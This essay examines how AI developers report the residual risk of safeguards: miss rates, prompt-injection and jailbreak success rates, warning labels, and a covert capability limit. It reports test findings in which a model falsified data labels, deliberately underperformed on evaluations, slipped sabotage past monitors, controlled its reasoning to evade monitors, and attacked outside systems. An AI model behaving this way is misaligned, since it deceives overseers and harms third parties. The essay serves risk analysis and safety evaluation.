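# How AI developers should communicate the residual risk of safety features

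## What residual risk is and who needs to know about it

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safety measures are in place. AI developers build many such measures into their products, such as filters meant to stop a model from helping with a cyberattack, and call them safety features or safeguards. All of them fail some of the time, and developers have to decide what to tell people about the failures.

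Claude Code, for example, is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic that uses a language model to edit files and run commands on someone's computer. Users once had to approve these commands, but in "auto mode" a second model reviews them and blocks those that look dangerous. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in one test the check blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands and let the other 116 through. A user who learns this still has to work out which jobs to leave to the check and which to keep watching.

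### A miss rate is not yet a risk

Safety engineers used the term "residual risk" before AI developers did. *Safety aspects* (2014), also called Guide 51, is a manual from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for committees that write safety standards. It defines residual risk as the risk that remains after risk reduction measures are in place, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), also called ISO 14971, defines both terms in almost the same way.

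By those definitions, the 116 commands are only part of a risk. They give a miss rate (or false-negative rate) of 11%, which is the share of dangerous cases that the safeguard lets through. The risk also depends on how often dangerous cases come up and how much damage they do. *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, by van Vroonhoven, the convener of the ISO 14971 working group, splits the probability of harm into P = P1 × P2, where P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation occurs and P2 is the probability that the situation then leads to harm. For a coding agent, P1 is the rate of dangerous commands times the miss rate. If one command in a thousand were dangerous (an invented figure), then with an 11% miss rate about one command in 9,000 would be dangerous and get through. P2 depends on where the agent is working. A deletion in a folder with a fresh backup takes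 a few minutes to undo, while a deletion in a company's live database may do far more damage.

The developer can estimate P1, at least roughly, but usually knows little about P2. Electropedia's *residual risk* (2013), an entry in an online dictionary of electrical terms, similarly distinguishes the risk that remains after the designer's measures from the risk that remains after the user's. A published failure rate describes the risk left after the designer's measures, and it is useful to readers because it helps them decide what measures to take themselves.

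The word "safe" makes residual risk harder to communicate. ISO/IEC warn that the public tends to take "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, when it properly means free from risk that is not tolerable. They advise replacing the term "safety helmet" with "protective helmet". By the same reasoning, "permission check" is a better name for an AI feature than "safety mode".

### Design, guard, inform

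Guide 51 also ranks the ways of reducing a risk. Designing out the hazard comes first, then guarding against it, then informing the user. ISO/IEC reason that a measure built into the design is likely to keep working, whereas even a well-designed guard can fail or people can defeat it, and users may not follow information. Information must therefore never replace a design change or a guard. Van Vroonhoven explains that a medical device manufacturer would first try to make a single-use device physically impossible to reuse. Covers, lead aprons and alarms are guards. A printed warning against reuse is the last option, used when neither design nor guards reduce the risk enough.

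An agent without network access cannot send a company's files to a stranger, and removing that access is about as close as AI products come to designing a hazard out. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the sandbox, which isolates the agent's tools, as safe but laborious, because each new capability needs configuring and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. People want agents because of what the agents can access, so developers rely heavily on guards instead. Because guards miss things, safety then depends more on what users are told than the standards recommend.

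Such a statement can do two jobs. In van Vroonhoven's account, disclosure of residual risk describes the risks that come with a device so that users can decide whether to use it at all, while information for safety tells them what to do or avoid. (ISO 14971 requires medical device manufacturers to disclose significant residual risks; any such duty on AI developers has to come from elsewhere in the law.) Anthropic does both in the current Claude Code documentation, writing that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and then that users should not treat it as a replacement for review on sensitive operations. Without the second statement, users would know that something might go wrong but not what to change.

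### Why safeguards miss

Many safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check the main model's inputs or outputs and block what looks harmful. To build one, the developer writes rules about what to allow and what to block, produces training examples that fit the rules, trains the classifier on them and tests it. In effect, the finished classifier places each case on a scale from plainly harmless to plainly harmful and blocks everything past a certain point. Cases in the middle are hard to judge because the same request can serve either purpose. For example, someone who asks for the weak spot in a piece of code may intend to repair it or to break in.

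Moving the blocking point towards the harmless end catches more dangerous cases, but it also raises the false alarm rate (or false-positive rate), the share of harmless cases that a safeguard blocks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses "safety margin" to mean the probably harmless requests that a classifier blocks on purpose, and says the company made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Anthropic can adjust the margin when it wants more confidence that the classifier will catch harmful requests.

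Auto mode illustrates the tradeoff between missing dangerous actions and blocking harmless ones. Anthropic found that a fast first filter, instructed to err towards blocking, missed 6.6% of a set of dangerous actions from real sessions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary harmless ones. A slower second stage then reviews whatever the filter flagged. With both stages running, the false alarm rate fell to 0.4%, but the miss rate rose to 17%. The second stage sees only blocked actions, so it can confirm or lift a block but can't catch dangerous actions the filter missed.

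Lowering one error rate usually raises the other, but a better classifier can reduce this trade-off. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind Fable 5's biology classifier and retrained it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that about 85% fewer biology questions went to a weaker model as a result. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally triggers on harmful requests, but it gave no miss rates alongside that figure. It is therefore hard to judge how much of the reduction was achieved without missing more harmful requests.

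Besides making sorting errors, safeguards can fail because people deliberately attack them. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, and Anthropic thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, and the agent follows them instead of the user's. For example, a web page might include a line telling the agent to download and run a script. Honest users can do little about jailbreaks, which are attacks by other users, but they are the victims of prompt injections and can take precautions if someone explains which content is risky.

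Testers measure both with an attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed. They calculate it per attempt or per scenario. A scenario is one test situation, which they may attack many times. If one attempt in ten succeeds in a scenario, the rate there is 10% per attempt, but the whole scenario counts as a success for the attacker. Each rate applies only to its test population, the set of cases on which the developer measured the safeguard, so the same product can have a miss rate of 11% in one test and 17% in another, and both figures can be correct.

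### Appropriate reliance

When a check is right most of the time, its users should aim for what research on human use of AI advice calls appropriate reliance, which means relying on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, insists that this is a matter of behaviour, not trust, because a person may distrust a system and have to use it anyway. A safeguard can be right or wrong, and a user can rely on it or not, so there are four possible outcomes.

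| | The user relies on the safeguard | The user does not rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| **The safeguard is right** | Appropriate reliance: the check passes a harmless command and the user gets on with other work | Under-reliance: the user rereads every harmless command, or switches the check off |
| **The safeguard is wrong** | Over-reliance: the check passes a command that deletes shared work, and nobody looks | Appropriate caution: the user reads the command and stops it, or has kept a backup |

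Experimenters usually build their version of this table around a decision that the person makes before seeing the AI's advice. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), for instance, over-reliance means that the user started with the correct answer and switched to a wrong one. That definition doesn't suit a permission check, because the user never forms a view of most commands. The definition in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) fits better because it also counts handing a task to a system when one should not. Most reliance on safeguards happens at that handover, when someone turns the feature on and walks away.

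Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes reliance in a narrow sense, which is acting as if all is well while an alarm is silent, from compliance, which is acting on the alarm when it sounds. Misses reduce this kind of reliance and false alarms reduce compliance, according to the literature reviewed in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (Drnec, Marathe and colleagues, 2016). Designers of industrial alarms often set thresholds very low to avoid misses, and *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* recounts that operators then hear so many false alarms that they respond slowly or stop responding.

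Suppose again that one command in a thousand is dangerous, and that auto mode's check misses 17% of dangerous commands and blocks 0.4% of harmless ones. If a user runs 100,000 commands, 100 are dangerous, and the check blocks 83 of them and misses 17. It also blocks about 400 harmless commands. More than four in five blocks are therefore false alarms, while 99.98% of the commands the check lets through are harmless. From daily use, this person would learn to see blocks as mostly a nuisance and to assume that any command the check allows is safe, so the 17 dangerous commands would come as a complete surprise. The user would not discover the mistake until something broke, which is a fair argument for putting the miss rate in writing.

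But a written statement can also mislead people. If it says only that a check stops nine dangerous commands in ten, someone may rely on the check to protect a live payment system. This is over-reliance, known as *misuse* in the older automation research that *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) summarises. People may also under-rely on the check, which is called *disuse*, if they are told only that it may miss dangerous commands. Someone who goes back to approving commands by hand is not necessarily better protected. By Anthropic's count, Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, although this doesn't prove carelessness, since most of those prompts concern harmless commands. Whether the safeguard is an improvement depends on the baseline it is compared with, such as no safeguard, an older model, or a human reviewer who reads every line.

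General cautions seem especially prone to this failure. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment with three interventions meant to improve how people rely on language models. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some set-ups, but they generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, and some participants grew more confident after making bad decisions. In the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, interventions helped in seven, hurt in five and had no explicit effect in six. Those experiments mostly studied novices receiving AI advice, so their results apply only loosely to safeguards. Still, it is evidently easier to make people warier than to help them rely on a system appropriately, which requires knowing where to be wary. In most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated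 something the user had said as permission. A user who knew this could give narrower instructions.

### Four readers and four places

Whether a risk is acceptable also depends on who is judging it. ISO notes that each party involved with a medical device can put a different value on the same risk. Readers of an AI risk statement also differ in what they have the power to decide.

Consumers decide whether to use the feature for a given task and what precautions to take. A plain explanation of which tasks they shouldn't use it for is more useful for these decisions than a failure rate.

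A developer who builds the model into another product has to decide which further safeguards to add and what should happen when a request is blocked. To do that, the developer needs details of the residual risk for each type of attack, and signals that software can read. People also need to know that a safeguard exists before they can rely on it appropriately. In June 2026 Anthropic apologised for shipping one of Fable 5's safeguards invisibly. In the statement, which the software blogger Willison (2026) reposted, the company promised to show users every switch to a weaker model and to give developers a reason for each refusal.

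Company administrators decide for others whether to allow a feature, make it the default or forbid it, so the launch announcement, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, described an off switch for them and a command for developers to turn the mode on. Administrators also have to consider the risk across the whole company. A programmer who runs 200 commands a day needs 500 working days to reach the 100,000 commands in the example above, but a firm with 500 such programmers reaches that number daily and has 17 misses a day.

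Regulators decide whether a product may stay on the market and whether the claims about it hold up. They look for substantiation, the evidence an advertiser must have before making a factual claim. Their decisions can be abrupt. On June 12, 2026, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users. Anthropic maintains that the bypass gave access to no capabilities that weaker models lacked. There was no agreed scale of jailbreak severity that the two sides could have used to settle the point, and the controls stayed until June 30.

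These readers see risk statements in four main places. The system card, in which a developer reports a model's tests, safeguards and known problems at release, has the most detail and suits regulators and developers. The launch post reaches people while they are deciding whether to adopt the feature, and it is also an advertisement. Documentation serves people who are setting the product up, especially administrators. The label inside the product is the only one that a consumer is likely to see without looking for it. (A security advisory, which tells the public what a flaw affects, how severe it is and what to do, comes only after someone has found the flaw.) ISO/IEC Guide 51 similarly directs safety information for physical goods to the product or its packaging, the point of sale or the manual, and cautions that unnecessary information there devalues essential information.

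Developers have the least space to explain risk inside the product, so they are most tempted to use a verbal label there, a word such as "low" or "rare" that stands for a level of risk. Anthropic shows a notice with a link to the documentation only the first time a Claude Code terminal session starts in auto mode by default. After that, the status bar reads "auto mode on", which doesn't describe the risk.

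## What developers now say about the limits of their safeguards

Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote at length about their safeguards when they released new models between June and September 2026. Anthropic introduced Fable 5 with a launch post and also published a 319-page *System Card* (2026) for the model. It published another *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 in September. OpenAI published *Path to Astra* (2026) two days before it released GPT-6 Astra, and accompanied the release with a short summary, *Safety overview* (2026), and the far longer *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The two companies' statements about the limits of their safeguards fall into six types.

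| Type | Example | Where it appears | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with an older model | "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol" | OpenAI, Astra overview | The safeguard has improved, from an unknown level to another unknown level |
| Absolute failure rate | "Astra refuses 91.5% of requests" | OpenAI, post before the Astra release | In that test, about one harmful request in 12 got past the model |
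| Verbal label | "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" | Anthropic, Fable 5 card, on breaking its cybersecurity safeguards | The developer is confident, but readers may imagine very different rates |
| "We have not found" | "We have not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 card | Testers looked and found nothing of that kind |
| General disclaimer | "likely impossible to completely prevent universal jailbreaks" | Anthropic, Fable 5 launch post | Some attack will succeed at some point |
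| Advice on what not to use the feature for | Auto mode does not replace review on sensitive operations | Claude Code documentation | Which jobs need another precaution |

A comparison shows readers the direction of change, but they need to know their own starting point to use it. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic's September update would mean roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. An engineer who used to get ten interruptions a day can now expect about four, while someone who got one a month will barely notice. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that his customers wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interruptions. Users keep count of these, but nobody keeps a similar count of the harmful requests that the safeguards miss.

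Developers still have a decent reason to publish comparisons. OpenAI builds many of its tests from cases that earlier models handled badly, and warns that the resulting error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. If the absolute figures overstate the danger, the gap between two models on the same test may be more informative than either figure. But the gap can exaggerate the newer model's improvement. For one set of jailbreak tests, OpenAI told its automated attackers to write prompts that would defeat past GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly. OpenAI points this out in the system card, but in the overview it describes the gap only with the word "significantly".

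An absolute rate shows readers how often a safeguard works, but only on the cases tested. When Fable 5 returned to the market in July, its new classifier blocked the bypass that led to the US export controls "in over 99% of cases", as Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. That figure is reassuring about one technique Anthropic already knew, but it doesn't show how well the classifier would block a new one.

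An average over all users can be useless to some of them. At launch, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. But the company had also set the model to pass most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, so a biologist would have run into the safeguards nearly all day. Both facts were in the same post, but the average was near the top and the exception was much further down.

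### How much a failed search proves

The value of a "we have not found" statement depends on how hard the testers looked. Anthropic reported that over 1,000 hours of testing in a bug bounty for Fable 5, which paid outsiders to find flaws, produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many kinds of request. In the same passage, it wrote that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had made progress towards one in a brief first attempt. Hours of testing are evidently a poor measure of effort when some testers are much better than others. The scope of the statement matters too. The one for Fable 5.1 covers only jailbreaks of "critical severity", which leaves open whether testers found milder ones.

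A count of attempts is more useful to readers because it lets them estimate how high the true success rate could be. If testers make *n* independent attempts and none succeeds, the highest success rate *p* that remains plausible at 95% confidence solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For large *n*, that is about 3/*n*. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had Astra label data for a simulated research project. According to OpenAI, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained what harm inaccurate data would do. By the formula, the true rate of falsification under those conditions is probably below 0.015%.

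But Apollo also ran 10,000 trials without the explanation, and Astra falsified labels in 17 of them, or 0.17%, which is more than ten times the limit just calculated. The formula works only for the prompts the testers used. Apollo was reluctant to draw strong conclusions from the low rates, because it had only three days for testing and Astra often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test.

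### From disclaimer to advice

A general disclaimer gives readers nothing to act on until the developer adds some detail. Before the Astra release, OpenAI warned that extra safety checks "can sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work", then explained that they might stop long-running agents, as well as work that has no obvious connection to cybersecurity. It added that someone using ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, might have to review an action before the task continued, while a task running through the API, the interface for other companies' software, would stop. A developer who reads this knows to write code that can handle a task stopping partway through.

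That warning is about false alarms, but advice about misses is harder to find. The Astra overview contains no advice on which tasks to keep away from the model, although a careful reader could work some out from figures in the system card.

### The GPT-6 Astra safety overview

OpenAI lists seven things to know about the launch of Astra. Five compare its safety with that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other two cover its hacking ability and a new monitoring system. OpenAI uses the phrase "significantly more robust" three times, each time without giving a rate. Only one comparison includes a number, and it concerns misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks.

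OpenAI had rates for most of these claims, and published them elsewhere in the same week.

| Claim in the overview | Figures published elsewhere |
|---|---|
| "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" | The model refuses 91.5% of requests in cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI, post before the release) |
| "significantly more robust to prompt injections" | It resists 99.79% of attacks in an internal test, up from 96.23%. In an outside test, attackers succeed within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time, down from 27.0% (OpenAI, system card) |
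| "significantly less likely" to take harmful actions at work | 3.0% of workplace tests end badly with the default settings, down from 8.0% (OpenAI, system card) |
| "roughly half as many flags" for serious misbehaviour | 34 flags in 54,218 tasks, against 73 (OpenAI, system card) |

The word "significantly" can describe very different reductions. In OpenAI's internal prompt-injection test, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of 18. In the outside test, by the security company Gray Swan, it fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, a factor of about three, and a persistent attacker still got through in about one case in 12. Someone deciding whether to let an agent read email from strangers would choose differently depending on which result they had in mind, and would care how often attacks still succeed. The overview is short, but it had room to include the outside test's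 figures.

The system card comes closest to giving advice in its workplace tests. OpenAI gave Astra tasks in realistic email, sales and project-management software, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. Under the default settings, which require the model to ask before certain actions, OpenAI reports unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of the relevant tests, data leaks in 4.5%, and no destructive actions. These rates are far higher than a normal office would see, because OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke mistakes. Still, an administrator can infer from them that human approval matters most for payments and for anything that sends data outside the company.

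The system card also contains evidence against OpenAI's claim in the overview that Astra is "stronger at respecting safety and security boundaries". OpenAI bases the claim partly on a test in which it placed a honeypot, a tempting target, next to very hard hacking exercises. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the honeypot in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. The UK AI Security Institute ran a similar test with simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to be on by mistake. Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, for example by trying to insert malicious code into someone else's open-source project, and in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions prohibited using it.

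Astra often suspected that these exercises were simulations, so the institute is unsure whether it would behave this way on real systems. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol may well be right too, but a reader of the overview alone would have expected a result much closer to zero and would have missed the useful precaution of writing the task's limits into the instructions. OpenAI does warn in the card that the honeypot result "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary". The overview at the top of the card also has a sentence directing readers to such limitations, but the version OpenAI posted separately lacks it.

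### Bad news in plain words

OpenAI checks Astra with monitors, separate AI systems that read the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In the overview's fifth point, which is its most direct about a weakness, OpenAI begins by stating that Astra's "monitorability has decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol". It adds that if testers instruct Astra to do badly on an evaluation, the model can do so undetected, and it can sometimes get sabotage past the company's internal monitors.

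This is another comparison without a rate, but it is more useful than "significantly more robust" because it specifies which safeguard got weaker and when it fails. OpenAI also explains why it released the model anyway. It says the failures appeared mostly when testers told Astra to evade monitoring, and that in other tests Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. Readers may find this argument too reassuring, since a monitor exists for the occasions when the model does misbehave, but they can at least dispute it because OpenAI published its reasoning.

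In one test reported in the system card, OpenAI asked models to control how they wrote their reasoning, for instance by alternating capital and small letters. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments), Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with that much control over its written reasoning could also leave out whatever a monitor looks for.

The overview left out some better news from the card, which was that Astra's actions exposed it more often than its predecessor's did. When testers told Astra to carry out sabotage secretly, monitors that could see its actions caught far more than monitors that read only its reasoning, and a very sensitive monitor with the full record missed almost nothing. OpenAI's production system did less well, and sometimes gave a case of sabotage too low a priority to alert the security team. A company building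 its own checks on Astra would want to know how much it helps to monitor actions, so that its checks cover what the agent does as well as what it writes about its plans.

### "Elevated Risk" labels and Lockdown Mode

OpenAI also puts some warnings inside its products. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (February 2026) announced a standard "Elevated Risk" label for a short list of existing features in ChatGPT, the Atlas browser and Codex. The label marks features, mostly ones that use the network, whose risks "aren't yet fully addressed by the industry's safety and security mitigations". For example, a developer who gives Codex internet access sees the label on the settings screen, with an explanation of what changes, what could go wrong and when such access is appropriate. The same screen lets the developer restrict the agent to approved websites.

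Users can tell from the label "elevated" that a feature is riskier than an unlabelled one, but they can't tell how risky either is, because OpenAI gives no rates. The explanation beside the label is more useful because it connects the warning to a decision the user is making at that moment.

OpenAI has also said it will remove the label from a feature when it decides that better security has made the feature safe enough for most people. It gives no threshold or test for this, so when a label disappears, users can't know whether attacks now fail more often or OpenAI has become more willing to accept them. A published threshold, such as a maximum attack success rate on a named benchmark, would settle that, but prompt-injection tests go out of date. OpenAI dropped two of its own from the Astra card after recent models had come close to perfect scores on them, yet Astra still failed 8.5% of the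 time against Gray Swan's attackers. If the threshold had been tied to one of those old tests, OpenAI would have removed the label too early.

Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI announced in the same post, is an optional setting that turns features off. It addresses a particular danger, which is that a prompt injection makes ChatGPT send private information to an attacker. OpenAI lists what the setting limits or disables:

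- live web access, which it replaces with stored copies of pages
- images in responses
- Deep Research, including shopping research
- Agent Mode
- network access from Canvas, the document and code editor
- live connections to other services
- file downloads

OpenAI calls these restrictions deterministic. Ordinary software enforces them, so an attacker can't get around them by persuading the model. In the terms of the safety standards, this is designing out a hazard. OpenAI writes that it disables some features because it can't give strong guarantees about data safety for them. The list of disabled features is therefore also an unusually concrete risk statement, since it shows where the company does not trust its other safeguards to prevent data leaks.

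The design of Lockdown Mode limits its protection. A stored web page can still contain hidden instructions, which might distort an answer even if they can't send data out. Administrators can also allow particular apps and actions for work that depends on them, and each exception gives data another possible way out.

OpenAI has changed its advice on who should use Lockdown Mode. In February it offered the setting only on its enterprise, education and healthcare plans, said it was meant for a small group such as executives and security teams, and told everyone else they probably didn't need it. In June it extended the setting to personal accounts and smaller businesses, and recommended it also for "moments when users are willing to trade elements of product functionality" for stricter protection. The later advice better supports appropriate reliance. Most people are not likely targets, but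 many occasionally upload a contract or a medical file, and they can turn the setting on when they do.

### The Fable 5 safeguard that users could not see

Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 described classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Fable's answers). When one triggered, Opus 4.8 would answer instead, and Anthropic promised that "Users will be informed whenever this occurs."

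Only the system card described the invisible safeguard for which Anthropic later apologised. It applied to requests for help with building frontier language models. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, reproduces the original passage, in which Anthropic wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but less well. Anthropic planned to weaken the answers by, for example, altering the user's prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity while it worked.

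Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If all the affected requests came from those organisations, and they sent no more traffic than average, at least 30% of their requests would have received a weakened answer. AI laboratories probably send much more traffic than average, so the true share would have been lower, but still far above 0.03%.

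The launch post's figure on interruptions didn't cover this safeguard either. Anthropic wrote that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch to Opus 4.8, but a session with secretly weakened answers would have counted among them.

Researchers found the passage within hours of the release. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, describes complaints from open-source developers and from safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. The policy analyst Dean Ball called the covert limits "secret sabotage". Some critics objected to any limit on AI research, so making the safeguard visible did not satisfy them. The secrecy was a separate problem, and it affected many more people than the safeguard itself did. Anyone working on machine learning who got a poor answer from Fable 5 could not tell whether the model had made an ordinary mistake or Anthropic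 had interfered, so it was sensible to trust all of its answers in that field a little less.

Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the launch but kept the restriction. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that the company defended the restriction partly on national security grounds, as a way to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to catch up in AI. Anthropic now visibly routes such requests to an Opus model in its apps and blocks them by default in the API.

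If people can see when a classifier triggers, those who want to evade it can keep rewording a request until it passes, and the developer may have to block more widely to compensate. Anthropic warned Goldman that users might experience more false positives as it refined the classifiers. Honest users are probably still better off with visible blocks, even if there are more of them, because they can rephrase a blocked request or take it to another model. They wouldn't know to do either if they didn't recognise that an answer had been weakened.

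The revised card of June 11 describes the visible safeguard in its section on new safeguards. Its changelog records that an initial version existed and that Anthropic has replaced the description. Readers who want the original wording have to look in copies such as Willison's.

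## Choosing which failure rate to report

A developer that decides to publish an absolute failure rate usually has several to choose from, and they can give very different impressions of the same product. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 shows how different, because its section on prompt injection reports results for four kinds of work: coding, using tools, operating a computer through its screen, and browsing the web. In each test, testers counted how often the agent followed an attacker's planted instructions. (The figures describe a model that is no longer Anthropic's newest, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its successor on November 9.)

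### Five results for one model

For each test, the table gives the result under the strongest safeguards for which Anthropic reports one. In all five, Anthropic left on its blocking classifiers, which send requests that look like hacking or dangerous biology to an older model. Injection probes, a separate safeguard, inspect what an agent's tools return before the model acts on it, and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction. Auto mode combines the probes with a check on the agent's actions.

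| Test | Safeguards on | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside benchmark, 37 scenarios | Blocking classifiers only | Up to 15 | 0.1% | 1.0% chance of a success within 15 attempts |
| Coding, original attacker | Classifiers and injection probes | 200 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 (45%) |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Classifiers and injection probes | 200 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 (90%) |
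| Operating a computer | Classifiers and injection probes | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 (14%) |
| Browsing | Classifiers and auto mode | 10 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The developer of Fable 5.1 could truthfully advertise that attacks on it succeed one time in a thousand, and a critic could truthfully say that an attacker succeeded in 90% of the coding scenarios.

In the executive summary, Anthropic highlights one of these results, calling Fable 5.1 its "most robust model to date" on the outside benchmark run by Gray Swan, but gives no rate. The claim is correct, since after 15 attempts attackers succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, 4.8% against Opus 5 and 9.2% against the best model from another company.

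But someone who reads only the summary will probably think it applies to prompt injection in general, and the coding tests don't support that. With probes on, the original coding attacker succeeded about five times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Opus 5, and more than 20 times as often as against Sonnet 5. Anyone who chose Fable 5.1 for coding because the summary called it the most robust would have been more vulnerable to that attacker than with either of the other two models.

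Anthropic had also singled out Gray Swan's benchmark in the summary of its June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Sticking to one benchmark has some merit, since readers can compare releases and the company can't pick whichever test went best, but it works only if the benchmark resembles what people use the product for. In the summary of its card for Opus 5.5, published three weeks after the one for Fable 5.1, Anthropic instead covered every prompt-injection test it reported. It wrote that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on each, then immediately described a weakness. This is still a comparison without a rate, but readers don't have to wonder how the model compared on the other reported tests.

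### Attempts and scenarios

In the coding tests, Gray Swan's automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, or 8,000 in all. The per-attempt rate is therefore out of 8,000 attempts, and the per-scenario rate is out of 40 scenarios.

If every attempt had the same chance *p* of success, independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. For the original attacker, with *p* at 2.05%, that comes to 19% after 10 attempts, 65% after 50 and 98% after 200. All but one of the 40 scenarios should therefore have broken within 200 attempts, but only 18 did.

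So some scenarios must be much easier to break than others. A rate of 2.05% means about 164 successes. Spread over the 18 broken scenarios, they average nine each, or 4.6% of the attempts there. In each of the other 22 scenarios, all 200 attempts failed. A programmer whose work resembles the 18 therefore faces more than twice the published per-attempt rate, while one whose work resembles the 22 faces very little risk from this attacker. Neither can tell which group they belong to. A description of what the broken scenarios had in common, too general to help attackers, would help both programmers more than a more precise overall rate.

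A per-scenario rate is also hard to interpret without the number of attempts per scenario. If the original attacker had stopped after ten attempts per scenario, it would have succeeded in about seven of the 40 scenarios on average, and fewer if its successes were concentrated in a few. The browser test allowed only ten attempts, which may explain part of the difference from the coding results. In the computer-use test, the attacker succeeded twice in 2,800 attempts, in two different scenarios, which the developer can report as 0.07% of attempts or 14% of scenarios.

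The choice of failure rate also affects how good a safeguard looks. Against the stronger coding attacker, the injection probes cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 56.87% to 12.80%, but cut the number of broken scenarios only from 38 to 36. Readers need both figures to see that the probes stop most attacks but barely hinder an attacker who can keep trying.

Even the ranking of models can depend on whether failures are counted by attempt or by scenario. Anthropic describes 12.80% as the lowest rate of any model in that test with safeguards on. This is true per attempt, where Sonnet 5's rate was 15.76%, but Sonnet 5 did slightly better by scenario, with 35 broken compared with 36. The difference of one scenario is probably chance, but the developer should still say that "lowest" refers to the rate per attempt.

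### Which reader needs which rate

The right failure rate to report depends mainly on how many times an attacker can try. Someone who asks an agent to summarise a few web pages will mostly encounter untargeted attacks, and probably each of them only once. For that person, the per-attempt rate is more informative, preferably broken down by type of task. The outside benchmark's overall figure of 1.0% after 15 attempts combines 4.1% for operating a computer, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for using tools. A consumer could act on that breakdown by having the agent connect directly to a service, when that would do, instead of operating the computer to reach it.

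People and organisations with enemies or something worth stealing, such as a bank or a popular open-source project, should assume that a failed attacker will try again, so they need the per-scenario rate after many attempts. For an organisation that uses Fable 5.1 for coding, the per-scenario figure of 36 of 40 is a better basis for planning than 12.80%. Its security team should assume that a skilled and patient attacker will eventually get through, and should limit what the agent can reach.

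Company administrators also face repeated attempts, because, as Anthropic points out, an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes instead of choosing one victim. If each agent that reads it has a 0.1% chance of obeying, the expected number of hijacked agents is one. If the agents fail independently, the chance that at least one obeys is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. But they all run the same model behind the same safeguards and read the same text, so they are likely to fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 99.9% chance that nothing happens and a 0.1% chance that the attacker hijacks all thousand. The average is still one, so a company that plans only from the average will not be prepared for a thousand hijacked agents at once.

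A developer who builds on the model through the API should first check whether their product will have the safeguards included in the rate. Anthropic runs injection probes in many of its own products. A developer who adds nothing comparable should look at the failure rates without probes, which for the original coding attacker are 9.26% of attempts and 31 of 40 scenarios.

Regulators need failure rates they can compare across companies, which requires using the same number of attempts. OpenAI's 8.5% for Astra and Anthropic's 1.0% for Fable 5.1 both come from Gray Swan and count attack success within 15 attempts. The safeguards may still differ, however. Anthropic had its models tested without protections specific to prompt injection, and it understands that Gray Swan tests other companies' models as the public gets them, with or without extra protection.

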